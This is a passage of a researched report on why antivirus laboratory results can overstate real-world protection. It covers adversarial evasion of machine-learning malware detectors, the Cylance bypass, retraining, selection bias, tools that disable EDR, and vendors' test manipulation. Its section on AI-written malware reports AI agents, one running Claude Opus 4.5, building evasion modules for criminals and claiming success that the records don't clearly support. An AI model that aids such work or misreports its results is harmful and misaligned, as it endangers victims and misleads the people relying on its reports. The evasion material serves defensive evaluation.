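| Average of all combinations | 43.3% | 78.8% |

Adapting nearly doubled the average success rate, which passed that of the prepared files within about three queries. An attacker who made random changes but could also submit up to 20 versions succeeded 59.4% of the time, more often than one who prepared files carefully but had only one try. A test that uses only fixed attacks prepared in advance may therefore miss much of what an attacker could achieve.

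These figures assume that the altered apps would work, because McFadden and colleagues calculated how each change would affect a detector's features instead of building and running every altered app. The figures also depend on how many VirusTotal engines must detect an app for it to be labelled malware. When the researchers raised that number from two to four, the attack's average success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They explain that the stricter rule made the malware easier to detect, which gave the attacker better substitutes to practise on.

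### Several stages, and simpler attacks

All of these attacks targeted static analysis, so a vendor can fairly object that they are weak evidence of how a complete product would perform. Ponte and colleagues partly answer this objection with their three-stage Windows detector. They altered 700 malicious programs to simulate attackers who knew nothing about the system, knew its signatures, knew its static model, or knew both.

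In the most robust version of the system, the signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Real vendors have many more signatures than the 236 public ones in this experiment and update them constantly, so the exact figures won't apply to a product. But a test that assumes the attacker can't learn the signatures may overestimate how well they work.

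In the version of the system that was fastest to train, the behavioural stage stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it, although the whole system detected about 96% of unaltered malware at a 1% false-alarm rate. Ponte and colleagues had trained that behavioural model on only 3,373 reports of program behaviour, and a commercial vendor with far more data could well do better. The researchers also didn't try to disguise the malware's behaviour, so their results may overestimate how well the system would resist an attacker who did.

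Ponte and colleagues also left out packing, the compression or disguise of a program's contents, although they note that attackers use it widely. A related common objection is that real attackers rarely need the optimised attacks that researchers study. Fleshman and colleagues found that packing files with a popular free tool cut one product's detection rate from 99.5% to 60.8%. Another product's rate rose from 91.9% to 95.2%, probably because that product could unpack the files.

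Research models did better in Ling and colleagues' study. Three common disguising tools succeeded at most 3.3% of the time when the models' false-alarm rate was 1%, though one tool succeeded 40% of the time against one model at a 0.1% rate. The objection is therefore a good reason to test simple tools first and report the results as a baseline, but not to assume a product is safe, since an attacker who can evade it with a free tool doesn't need a more sophisticated method.

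### The Cylance case

In 2019, researchers showed how badly CylancePROTECT, a product built around a machine-learning model, could fail when someone studied the model. A year earlier, its maker Cylance (2018), which BlackBerry later bought, had promoted the product with a test in which a version from May 2015 stopped nine malware families that appeared an average of 25 months later.

SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018) describes an offline test. Cylance sponsored it and chose the models, according to Asia Pacific Security Magazine's *SE Labs test shows CylancePROTECT identifies and blocks threats*. Using models older than the malware is a good way to measure how well a model ages. But SE Labs used threats it had found, so the test didn't show what would happen if someone altered malware to fool the model being tested.

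On 18 July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published such an attack. According to its researchers' summary in the AI Incident Database, they analysed the product's engine and model and found a simple change that made the model misclassify many different malicious files. The change worked on all ten top malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that, according to one of the researchers, the project took about a week, including the write-up.

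A query budget doesn't describe this attack well, because the researchers did the hard work in advance, on a model they could study closely, and could then reuse the result on one file after another. Counting only the attempts per file would have missed most of the effort behind the first evasion and overstated the effort behind the next hundred. Testers should therefore also report how much preparation an attack needed.

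BlackBerry (2019) replied three days later that this was not a "universal bypass", because it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering with a file's features, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It had already fixed the scoring in its cloud and promised an update for customers' machines within days.

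BlackBerry was right to point to the other layers, because the success rates measure only the model's judgement of files, not how often the product's memory defence or script control would have stopped the malware once it ran. But the weakness was serious even by the company's own figures. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that coordinates reports of security flaws, wrote in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the bypass succeeded about 85% of the time in the researchers' tests and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. It added that an attacker would need little effort or skill.

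The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop the specific attack and make similar ones harder to find. It also warned that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering, and advised customers not to rely on the model alone.

BlackBerry then asked SE Labs to test the repaired product. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs altered widespread malware using the researchers' technique and some others, and that the new version detected every sample. The report omits the number of samples and the false-alarm rate, and it doesn't mention anyone studying the new model for weak points, as Skylight had done with the old one. The retest is good evidence that BlackBerry fixed the original flaw, but it does little to rule out that another week of work would have found a new one.

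The case partly supports vendors who object that they update their products too quickly for published attacks to matter, since Cylance responded within three days. But it could do so only because the researchers published their work, and a criminal who found the same weakness would have had good reason to keep it secret. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, questioned the researchers' decision not to warn the company first.

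### Retraining on evasive files

The usual way to make a model harder to evade is adversarial training. Developers attack their own model, label the files that evaded detection as malicious, add them to the training data, and train the model again. They can repeat this many times.

Retraining a detector on files from an attack helps it resist that attack, but often less than one would like. Ling and colleagues retrained three models on files from their attack and then attacked them again. The attack's success rates fell from between 97% and 99% to 51%, 55% and 83%, and retraining barely changed how well the models detected ordinary malware.

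They also tried to detect their altered files using rules based on full knowledge of the attack. One rule caught 97% of the altered files but flagged 52% of harmless programs. A stricter combination of rules flagged only 3% of harmless programs but caught just 68% of the altered files. Testers therefore need to measure false alarms again after any repair, because a vendor could appear to fix a detector by making it flag every program.

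Fleshman and colleagues found that a model could learn to recognise programs altered by their code-hiding tool with 97.6% accuracy. They point out that a detector retrained on these programs might improve only against that tool, so testing it with the same tool would no longer show how it handles new attacks.

McFadden and colleagues measured this problem by retraining detectors for 15 rounds on files from either their own attack or an older one, then testing the retrained detectors against both attacks. The attackers had full access to the detectors.

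| Source of the training files | Success of the new attack | Success of the older attack |
|---|---|---|
| New attack | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Older attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

A developer who retrained on the older attack and tested only with that attack would report that it succeeds 36% of the time, but the new attack would still succeed 62% of the time. Training on the new attack gave much better protection against both, probably because the new attack produced a wider variety of evasive files.

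Even this protection was limited to the kinds of change used in retraining. In a further experiment, McFadden and colleagues retrained detectors using only half of the possible changes. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who could use all the changes succeeded 91.3% of the time. The retraining also lowered the detectors' average F1 score on ordinary apps from 0.80 to 0.75 in the first month of testing.

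Routine updates can also undo some of the benefit of retraining. When the researchers updated their retrained detectors every month with new apps but no new evasive ones, the success rate of an attacker with full access rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding new evasive apps to each update kept the rate at 0.6%.

These very low figures are for attackers that didn't adjust to the retrained detectors. Against the same kind of retrained detector, a fixed attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time over three years, while an attacker that could adapt to the new version succeeded 9.9% of the time in the two-year test. Both are good results for the defender.

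## Why protection in the field can differ from the test result

Criminals try their malware on antivirus products before releasing it, much as researchers do when they play the attacker in adaptive tests. Laboratories then test the products on only the part of that malware that somebody finds, so a protection rate of 99.9% can be accurate for the test set but too high for the attacks that customers face. Unlike the laboratory's machines, some customers' computers are offline or badly configured, and on others an intruder has already switched off the security software.

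### The selection argument

The argument that tests flatter the products has four steps:

1. A laboratory can only collect malware that somebody has found.
2. People usually find malware because some product detected it.
3. Attackers who check their malware before release keep changing it until the products they care about don't detect it.
4. Tests therefore contain too few of the attacks that do the most damage.

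A laboratory can only collect malware that somebody has found. One limit of laboratory tests, according to Fernandez (2012), is that they don't evaluate products against "yet-to-be-discovered threats". Staged attacks are an exception, although they usually rely on known tools.

There is weaker support for the claim that when malware is found, some product has usually detected it. Ransomware victims learn of the attack when they can't open their files, even if no product raised an alert. A crawler can also come across a malicious site before any vendor has a detection for the file on it. In *A Followup About AV Test Reports*, the programmer O'Callahan (2017) based the selection argument on the assumption that AV-Comparatives got its samples from the same sources as the vendors. A reader pointed out that the laboratory ran its own crawler. O'Callahan accepted the correction but replied that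 the delay between finding a sample and testing it was still unknown.

AV-Comparatives' web test can include malware released the same morning, while its file test of March 2026 gave vendors about a month to catch up. That delay makes the selection argument much stronger against the file test than against the web test. The argument still partly applies to the web test, because a crawler is unlikely to find an attachment that an attacker emails to a single company.

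### Checking malware before release

The best-documented step is that criminals check their malware against antivirus programs. In May 2025, Dutch, US and Finnish authorities took down AVCheck, one of the largest services that let malware developers see whether various antivirus programs would detect their files. According to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, the suspects in Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware services, commonly used such services. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, links the seized sites to known ransomware groups.

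The authorities also seized sites that sold "crypting", which disguises malware so that antivirus programs have trouble recognising it. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade. The FBI connected one of them, Cryptor.biz, to at least 37 other investigations. Prices for such services ranged from $15 to $1,000. heise online's *Operation Endgame* explains that VirusTotal would be a poor substitute for AVCheck because it keeps every file, and AVCheck's customers paid for discretion.

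Business products are harder for criminals to obtain, since vendors try not to sell to them. The security company SentinelOne, quoted by Lawfare, describes an underground market for buying, selling and renting access to enterprise security tools, partly for this kind of testing.

This evidence shows that checking is common, but not how often it succeeds. A web filter or behavioural detection on the victim's machine may still stop a file that passes the check, and the attacker's advantage shrinks once vendors get a copy. Checked malware can also end up in the tests. If an attacker sends a file to thousands of people, a laboratory may well find it while it is still fresh. The tests are most likely to leave out malware that is used on only a few targets. It is therefore plausible that they leave out the most damaging attacks, especially for organisations with determined enemies, but nobody has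 measured this.

### When 5% of attacks are out of reach

Let q be the share of attacks that use malware a laboratory could find. Then:

field protection = q × rate on findable malware + (1 − q) × rate on the rest

With invented numbers, suppose that q is 95% and that a product stops 99.9% of the findable malware but only 50% of the rest:

0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 0.974

The product stops 97.4% of all attacks and misses 2.6%, which is 26 times the 0.1% it missed in the test. About 96% of those misses come from the 5% of attacks that the laboratory couldn't find. The next table keeps the 99.9% test result and varies the other two numbers, which are also invented.

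| Share of attacks that are findable (q) | Rate on the rest | Field protection | Misses compared with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 99.4% | 6 times |
| 95% | 90% | 99.4% | 6 times |
| 95% | 50% | 97.4% | 26 times |
| 95% | 0% | 94.9% | 51 times |
| 80% | 0% | 79.9% | 201 times |

O'Callahan's hypothetical example resembles the last row. In the test he discussed, Microsoft stopped 1,570 of 1,619 samples (97%). He supposed that 20% of real attacks used new malware that no product could stop, which would lower Microsoft's rate to 77.6% and the best product's to 79.9%.

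A protection rate of zero is too pessimistic for at least some new malware, since the consumer products in AV-Comparatives' staged test stopped most of the newly built files. But nobody had adapted those files to a particular product, so the rate could be much lower for malware that criminals have checked. The share q is even harder to estimate, because that requires counting attacks that nobody has found.

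The formula also shows why a ranking might not hold in the field. A product that scored 99.0% in the test but stopped 75% of the remaining malware would stop 97.8% overall, more than the product that scored 99.9% in the test.

### Counting files or counting victims

Even for malware that laboratories can find, counting every file once may misrepresent how well a product protects customers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers encounter 1,000 malicious files a total of one million times. One product misses five files that customers encounter ten times each. Another misses a single file that they encounter 50,000 times. The first product has a protection rate of 99.5% by files and 99.995% by encounters, while the second has 99.9% by files and 95% by encounters.

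AV-Comparatives (2013) used Microsoft's telemetry to estimate how much the samples missed in its September 2013 file-detection test were likely to affect customers. The analysis involved no new testing. AV-Comparatives later did the same for its March 2014 test.

Weighting brings a test closer to what a typical customer encounters, but it can't account for undiscovered malware, because telemetry can only count files that somebody has recognised as malicious. The weights also reflect how often people encounter a file, not how much damage it does, so malware built for one company has almost no weight even if it puts that company out of business.

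### Connections, settings and unread alerts

Products run under better conditions in a laboratory than on many customers' machines. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test July-October 2020* (2020) describes arrangements with internet providers to keep each machine's connection stable. In AVLab's *Assessment of effectiveness of protection against in-the-wild threats in the Windows environment* (2025), every product had an active connection and all its modules for scanning and classifying downloaded files switched on. A customer's laptop may have no connection and some of those modules switched off. Detection rates in AV-Comparatives' offline scans show that some products depend heavily on the cloud.

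Customers postpone updates, which leaves known flaws unpatched. According to ESET (2026), whose staff monitor customers' networks, attackers began many intrusions in the first quarter of 2026 by exploiting older flaws such as Log4Shell, which became public in 2021.

Detecting an attack may not protect a network if nobody acts on the alert, as a breach at a US federal agency shows. According to the advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, as quoted by Anvilogic, attackers got in on 11 July 2024 through a known flaw in a server. Four days later, the agency's EDR software detected one of their tools on that server, but nobody saw the alert, and the intrusion went unnoticed for three weeks. One public web server had no endpoint protection. CISA (2025) lists the failure to review EDR alerts continuously among its main lessons. AV-Comparatives' EPR test could have credited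 the product with a "passive response" for such an alert, on the assumption that staff would act on it.

Relying on one product can also be a mistake, even if it is well rated. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes how the agency's own testers broke into an organisation's network and took control of its Windows domain. CISA concluded that the organisation had relied too heavily on EDR and had too little protection at the network level.

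### Attackers who disable the product first

Many ransomware attackers now turn off the security software instead of hiding from it. After breaking in and gaining high privileges, they run a tool, known in the industry as an "EDR killer", that disables the product or stops it from detecting activity before they encrypt files. ESET's *EDR killers explained*, published in March 2026, covers almost 90 of these tools in active use, and by the middle of the year ESET (2026) had documented more than 100.

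ESET says tools that disable security products are popular because they let the ransomware itself stay simple. Ransomware developers release new versions often, and checking that each one escapes detection takes time. Encryption is also hard to disguise because the program has to change a great many files quickly. Disabling the security product gets past all its layers of protection at once. Some tools leave the product running but cut its connection to the vendor's servers, so a customer can lose cloud protection while the computer is still online.

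Most laboratory tests don't measure how well a product resists being disabled. In a test with collected malware, a product gets full credit for recognising a ransomware file, but it can't detect that file on a user's computer once it has been shut down. Staged tests come closer to measuring this, because some of their attacks interfere with the product's monitoring.

Configuration affects the outcome here too. Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025) describes how the Chaos ransomware group switched off EDR protection in one case, and argues that good security practice could have prevented it. MS-ISAC's *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026) advises US state and local governments to check that their products' tamper protection is on and working. Qilin accounted for the second-highest number of ransomware incidents that these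 governments reported to MS-ISAC.

ESET believes the spread of these tools shows that EDR is still a significant obstacle for ransomware groups, ITWeb reports. Apostol's *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats* says Kaspersky found that the share of organisations affected by ransomware fell in every region in 2025.

### Intrusions that need little malware

An attacker with a stolen password may not need malware at first. In early 2026, ESET's monitoring teams saw intruders use Windows' built-in administration tools and ordinary remote-support software. A company's own technicians use these programs every day, so a product can't simply block them. It has to infer from context who is using them and why.

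Sophos (2026) traced 67% of the incidents its teams investigated to attacks on identity, for example through stolen login details or missing multifactor authentication. The attackers often needed no new tools or techniques. The findings are based on 661 serious cases in 70 countries, handled between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Sophos' *Stopping real-world attacks*.

The 67% figure is the share of attacks involving stolen identities among the cases Sophos investigated, not among all attacks. Sophos investigates attacks that got far enough to need it, so its cases leave out malware that a product blocked. Laboratory tests have roughly the opposite bias, towards malware that products can stop. Still, the figure shows that many serious intrusions begin in a way that a test with malicious files or web addresses doesn't cover.

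### Fifty laptops in Montreal

One way around these problems is to watch what happens on real people's computers. In *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018) report what they call a clinical trial of an antivirus product. From November 2011 to February 2012, 50 people used identical Windows 7 laptops as their own, with Trend Micro's OfficeScan installed. Every month the researchers inspected each laptop with diagnostic tools to find anything the product had missed.

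The product caught 95 different threats on 19 laptops. It missed 20 more, which the researchers found on ten laptops, so its success rate was 83% (95 of 115). AV-Comparatives and another laboratory had given it 98% and 99% for the same period.

Most of the gap between the field and laboratory rates depends on what counts as a threat, so it is not strong evidence that the laboratory rates are too high. Twelve of the 20 misses were unwanted software, such as browser toolbars, and seven were adware. Only one was plainly malicious, a fake antivirus program that demanded payment. Without the unwanted software, the field rate rises to 92%. If only the fake antivirus counts as a miss, it is about 99%, the same as in the laboratories.

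The trial was also small. If the threats were independent, the uncertainty range around the 92% would be roughly 85% to 96%, but the true range is wider because one participant accounted for 28 detections. Trend Micro partly funded the trial, although the results were not favorable to its product.

The researchers couldn't fully avoid the selection problem either. They judged suspicious files partly by looking them up on services such as VirusTotal, so they would also have missed malware that was unknown to everyone and left no visible trace. They learned of the fake antivirus only because its victim called. In about half of the reports on missed threats, the user had noticed nothing strange.

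The trial is more useful for showing how much exposure varies. People who used peer-to-peer file sharing had about 14 times the odds of encountering malware, although the trial had so few participants that the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 71. Seventeen of the 95 detected threats had arrived on USB sticks or external drives, which a web test doesn't cover.

A much larger 2016 study by Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues compared several products using data from Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool and Windows Defender, collected from what they describe as billions of machines. The products' ranking changed considerably with users' age group, gender and socio-economic status, so no single ranking can be right for every customer. This may be because different people encounter different malware. In a related study of three million devices, younger users encountered more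 malware overall, but older users were more susceptible to ransomware and fake antivirus programs.

Microsoft's data are incomplete too, because an infection that Microsoft's tools don't recognise can't count against any product. Microsoft also sells a competing product, and at least one of the researchers worked there. Both field studies predate the current wave of tools for disabling security software. As of 2018, Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues knew of no other clinical trial of an antivirus product. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a trial with only 50 people produces few infections to analyse.

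### Malware written with AI

Attackers now use language models to help build and test malware. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a private laboratory in which an attacker tried malware against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Several AI agents, one of them running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, produced nearly 80 modules to try more than 70 evasion techniques. Sophos linked the work to known ransomware and data-theft operations. ThaiCERT passed on a warning about the project in June 2026, in *Threat Actors Leverage AI to Develop Automated Malware Testing Platform*.

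The agents reported that most attempts failed at first but that almost all the modules got past the products after several rounds. The project's records don't clearly support that claim, and Sophos couldn't explain the discrepancy. Sophos found that AI mainly coordinated the work and helped with experiments, while people reviewed the results and decided what to change. The attacker was in effect running an adaptive test. Sophos discovered the laboratory because an unfamiliar computer in a customer's account set off alerts, so testing against a live product can also expose the attacker.

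Investigators usually can't prove that a model wrote a given piece of malware. ESET strongly suspects that some tools that disable security software, including one used by the Warlock ransomware group, were developed with AI assistance, but notes that no forensic marker reliably separates AI-written code from human code. In the second half of 2025, ESET identified PromptLock, which uses a language model to write its scripts during an attack, as the first known AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock later turned out to be a university prototype.

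It isn't known whether any of this has lowered protection. Laboratory scores in 2026 are still close to the maximum, but the laboratories don't report separate rates for AI-written samples. Scores would also stay steady if AI mainly helped attackers with malware that the tests don't include. In the formula, easier checking would reduce q, the product's rate on the remaining malware, without necessarily affecting its rate on the samples that laboratories find.

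### The malware most people meet

The tests are still relevant to most home users, despite the selection argument. Criminals who steal passwords in bulk need to reach many computers, which makes their malware easy to find. Netherlands Police's *Operation Endgame* reports that in June 2026 police took the password stealers Amadey and StealC offline and found more than 20 million of their victims' login credentials. StealC was a target again in November, along with CastleRAT and Gootloader. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) describes programs of this kind as a way for ransomware gangs to get into corporate networks, so common malware is a serious problem for companies too.

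These are well-known families, and a test built from widespread malware should include programs like them. A product that lets many of them through is a poor choice for almost anyone, and the tests are good at identifying such products.

But products can miss a new file from a known malware family, because the people behind widespread malware can disguise each new version and check it against antivirus products before sending it out. A month-old sample of StealC is less useful for predicting whether a product will stop tomorrow's version than one collected this morning. For common malware, tests that use live samples are therefore the better guide. The millions of stolen credentials don't show how often products failed, because neither account of the operations reports how many victims had an up-to-date product running.

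## How vendors pay for, contest and advertise test results

Buyers often hear about an antivirus test from a vendor whose product did well in it. By then, the vendor may have bought the right to use the laboratory's logo, studied the samples its product missed and persuaded the laboratory to withdraw some of them. These practices are normal and don't make a result wrong, but they influence which results buyers see. In 2015, laboratories also caught two vendors tuning their products for the tests.

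### What the fees pay for

Vendors finance much of the testing industry, mostly by paying for services connected with the tests. The table combines AV-Comparatives' account of its funding, SE Labs' *Public and private testing* and AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026).

| Laboratory | Cost of entering a public comparative test | What vendors pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Comparatives | None | Consultancy and feedback after the test, use of logos, commissioned tests |
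| SE Labs | None | Consultancy, reports on a single product, licences to redistribute reports |
| AVLab | None for a single test, a set fee for continuous participation | Detailed data, help with errors, use of logos, certificates and reports |

A vendor that pays nothing can still appear in AVLab's test results. AVLab sends it basic data about its product's performance, but not the detailed technical information that paying vendors get or the right to use AVLab's certificate in its marketing.

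AV-Comparatives began charging vendors in 2008 because its costs had become too high. It announced a "participation fee" that covered both the use of awards in marketing and information about missed malware and false alarms, and said the fee didn't influence results. *Fee structure* adds that vendors could pay less if they wanted fewer services. The laboratory also receives money from the European Union, the regional government of Tyrol and the University of Innsbruck, and it doesn't accept advertising.

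These arrangements still give a laboratory a reason to grant awards, because a vendor is unlikely to pay for a logo after a bad result. The laboratory could please its customers without falsifying anything, by choosing easier samples or setting a lower pass mark. In March 2026, AVLab certified 16 of the 17 products it tested, and a high pass rate helps it sell certificates. But AVLab had raised its pass mark two months earlier, which suggests that selling more certificates wasn't its only aim.

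Certificates are useful for more than advertising. According to SE Labs' *Testing security vendors*, Microsoft accepts an A, AA or AAA award as the certification a vendor needs to join the Microsoft Virus Initiative. Members can use a Windows feature that lets security software start early in the boot process.

### Results that vendors can keep private

SE Labs does most of its testing in private. Vendors in its comparative tests must agree to publication before the test starts, because only one can come first. A vendor that pays for a report on its own product can see the result before deciding whether to publish the report.

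SE Labs refuses to publish comparative tests sponsored by one of the vendors in them because, it says, readers might wonder how many unpublished tests came before the "right" result. The same doubt applies to reports on single products. SE Labs suggests that readers can combine several of these reports into their own comparison, but it would include only results that vendors were willing to show.

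A product that misses 10% of attacks has about a 7% chance of a perfect score in one test of 25. If its vendor pays for five such tests with different attacks and publishes only the best result, the chance rises to about 31%. A buyer who sees that report can't tell how many tests the vendor paid for.

AVLab gives vendors more control over its comparative test. It sends them initial data after the test, and once they have given feedback, they can opt out if they give a reason. If both sides in a dispute agree, AVLab may also remove samples, withhold a product's result or publish it without the product's name. A vendor therefore has several possible ways to keep a poor score out of the public table. The March results don't show whether any vendor used them.

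### What AMTSO checks

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), founded in 2008, is an association of vendors, testers and others interested in testing. Vendors and testers both help run it. In 2025, its members elected two board members from testing laboratories (AV-TEST and SecureIQLab) and two from vendors (OPSWAT and Gen, which owns Avast and Norton), as AMTSO (2025) announced. Another election that AMTSO announced had the same split.

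AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) names 15 current members of the group behind it. Ten worked for vendors and two for testing laboratories, so vendors had more weight. AMTSO has since moved to version 1.3, but the 2019 text explains how the system works.

Before a test, the laboratory must notify vendors and provide a plan that covers the purpose, the products, the source of the samples, the scoring and the policy on disputes. Afterwards, it must publish a detailed method and the product versions. It must also disclose who funded the test, any other services it sold to the vendors, how it obtained the products and any important conflicts of interest. The laboratory should also report whether it knows that a product had already encountered the samples.

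A vendor that chooses to become a "participant" has the right to check its product's configuration and publish a comment on the results. In return, it must tell the laboratory about any important difference between the tested product and the one customers receive. AMTSO calls a version made to do especially well in tests a "golden sample". The laboratory can charge for entering the test but can't charge extra for participant status, as AMTSO (2019) confirmed when it checked a test by the laboratory MRG Effitas.

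Vendors that decline participant status can still be tested, but they don't make the same disclosures. In AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), only Avast and Avira were participants. The other six, among them Microsoft, ESET and Bitdefender, were "included". AMTSO confirmed that the test complied with its standard, which doesn't require every vendor to become a participant.

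Compliance mainly requires openness and equal treatment. AMTSO states that its standard isn't meant to assure the accuracy of test results, and that confirming a test's compliance doesn't endorse the test or any product. The 2019 standard sets no minimum number of samples and doesn't require testing against an adaptive attacker. A laboratory could therefore comply with a small test that every product passes easily, as long as it disclosed how it ran the test.

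### Thirty-eight disputes in 2017

After a test, vendors can try to have samples removed from the results. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* gives figures for one round. The post has no date, but AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test March 2017* links to it as background to that month's test. A Dell forum post, *AV-Comparatives Malware Protection Test March 2017*, lists 21 products and 37,999 samples, which match the 21 products and "about 38,000" samples in the laboratory's undated post.

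Nine of the 21 vendors gave feedback. AV-Comparatives received 38 disputes and accepted 25. It had removed some samples before any vendor complained. None of the disputed files was corrupted or clearly harmless, so the disagreement was mostly about whether risky programs counted as malware. The laboratory also reports that vendors sometimes dispute clearly malicious samples, and that it rejects those disputes.

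The disputes didn't affect any awards in 2017. Even if one product had missed all 25 samples in the accepted disputes, removing them would have raised its protection rate by less than 0.07 percentage points. Twenty-five misses would matter more now because AV-Comparatives uses only 10,000 samples. They would lower a product's rate by 0.25 points, and the 14 products in the top cluster in March 2026 were only 0.07 points apart.

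A dispute process makes results more accurate if vendors point out real mistakes. But vendors have no reason to dispute a bad sample that their product detected, so the process can also favour those with the time or money to check their misses. AMTSO allows laboratories to restrict disputes to paying customers. If access was limited and only some vendors took part, the laboratory has to say so beside the scores. In the 2017 test, some of the 12 vendors that gave no feedback may have left that to the company that supplied their engine.

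### The products that Qihoo and Tencent submitted

In April 2015, three laboratories found that the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 had been sending them products with different settings from those its customers used. According to their joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior* (2015), every product that Qihoo submitted had Bitdefender's engine switched on and Qihoo's own QVM engine switched off. As far as the laboratories could tell, the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings.

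The laboratories' data indicated that customers using the normal settings would get considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. The laboratories revoked all of Qihoo's certifications and rankings for the year. By then, Qihoo had tied for first with Bitdefender and Kaspersky in AV-TEST's latest Windows 8.1 test, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*.

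Qihoo rejected the accusation. It argued that the laboratories tested for the habits of Western users, and that some popular Chinese add-ons they treated as malware were legitimate. It also claimed that all Chinese vendors adjusted their products for foreign tests. Qihoo said it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product, and had left Bitdefender's engine off by default because many customers had slow computers. The laboratories said Qihoo had confirmed the different engine settings only after several requests.

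Slow performance is a sensible reason to ship a product with one engine switched off, but a vendor shouldn't let readers think that a test run with different settings applied to them. Even if Qihoo told the laboratories about the change, its customers still saw a score for settings that most of them didn't have.

During the same investigation, the laboratories found settings marked with the names of testing laboratories in products from Baidu and Tencent. They accepted the companies' explanations because they found no evidence that the settings gave either product a significant advantage. But within a week, they withdrew Tencent's rankings over a different problem. The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) reports that Virus Bulletin had found changes in all recent public versions of Tencent's products that were clearly meant to improve their scores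 in AV-TEST's speed test and that brought ordinary users little benefit.

The laboratories confirmed this by renaming the tools in the speed test. iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* reports that Tencent's product then became much slower. The manipulation affected the speed scores, but skipping files because of their names can also leave a security gap.

A laboratory that compares the submitted product with a copy obtained as an ordinary customer can catch the kind of change Qihoo made. The check isn't foolproof, since Qihoo had also put the altered version on what looked like public parts of its websites. It wouldn't have exposed Tencent, because customers had the same version as the laboratory.

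AMTSO now prohibits vendors from changing a product during a test specifically to affect the result, for example by adding features that respond to a known test environment. In its plan for 2026, AVLab suggests that vendors who publish threat statistics identify its server by internet address and exclude the server's data. This is a reasonable way to keep test malware from distorting the statistics, but a dishonest vendor could use the same address to recognise the test machines and treat them differently.

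### Who may test a product

NSS Labs, an American testing company, said in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it paid all the costs of its comparative tests and wouldn't accept money from vendors for them. It advised readers to "follow the money" and to assume that a vendor had paid for any test that nobody failed. That assumption is too simple. All six products in SE Labs' enterprise test of spring 2026 got the top award, and easy attacks or a small field of strong products could explain that without any payment. NSS Labs also had a commercial interest of its own, since it sold its reports.

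CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs in 2017 to stop the lab from publishing a test of CrowdStrike's product. CrowdStrike alleged that NSS Labs had obtained the product by "fraudulent means", according to a user's summary in the forum thread *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*. The court refused to block publication, and NSS Labs released the results. In 2019, the companies settled and NSS Labs retracted its results for CrowdStrike, acknowledging that they were inaccurate.

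In 2018, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO under competition law. It accused the vendors of working together through AMTSO against testers that didn't follow AMTSO's standard. According to the forum summary, NSS Labs also complained that several vendors' licences prohibited comparative testing. AMTSO says that testers should have access to every product, and that communication between vendors and testers makes tests fairer. A court dismissed the claims against AMTSO in August 2019, and NSS Labs closed the following year.

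The retraction weakens the view that NSS Labs was simply a truthful tester whom vendors wanted to silence. It also shows why a vendor should be able to check how a laboratory has configured its product. But the complaint about licences was still serious, because a vendor that can forbid publication can suppress an accurate bad result as easily as a mistaken one. Licence terms of this kind prevented Fleshman and colleagues from naming the four antivirus products they tested in 2018.

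AMTSO's 2019 standard gives testers some protection. A laboratory doesn't have to leave out a product because its vendor asks. The standard also bars vendors from interfering with the use of legally obtained products, but only if they chose participant status. These rules can't override a licence.

### Total Defense and Bitdefender's engine

In April 2026, Total Defense (2026) advertised the ADVANCED+ award that its Essential Anti-Virus had earned in AV-Comparatives' file test the month before. The company gives the test date and links to the report. AV-Comparatives asks anyone who quotes its results to name the source and the date (*Press Center*).

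Total Defense explains that the test examines a product's "core detection engine", then lists Bitdefender among the well-known brands it competed with. It doesn't mention that its own product uses Bitdefender's engine, although AV-Comparatives notes this in a footnote to its report.

Using another company's engine doesn't make the protection worse for the customer. Total Defense missed nine of the 10,000 samples and Bitdefender missed six, a difference that could easily be chance, and both raised four false alarms. But Total Defense's result is mostly evidence about Bitdefender's technology. A buyer who already uses Bitdefender and wants a second opinion from an unrelated engine, for example on another computer in the same office, wouldn't get one from Total Defense.

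Total Defense correctly advertises ADVANCED+ as the highest possible award but doesn't say that nine other products also received it. It also leaves out its protection rate of 99.91%, which tied with VIPRE's as the lowest in the top cluster of 14 products.

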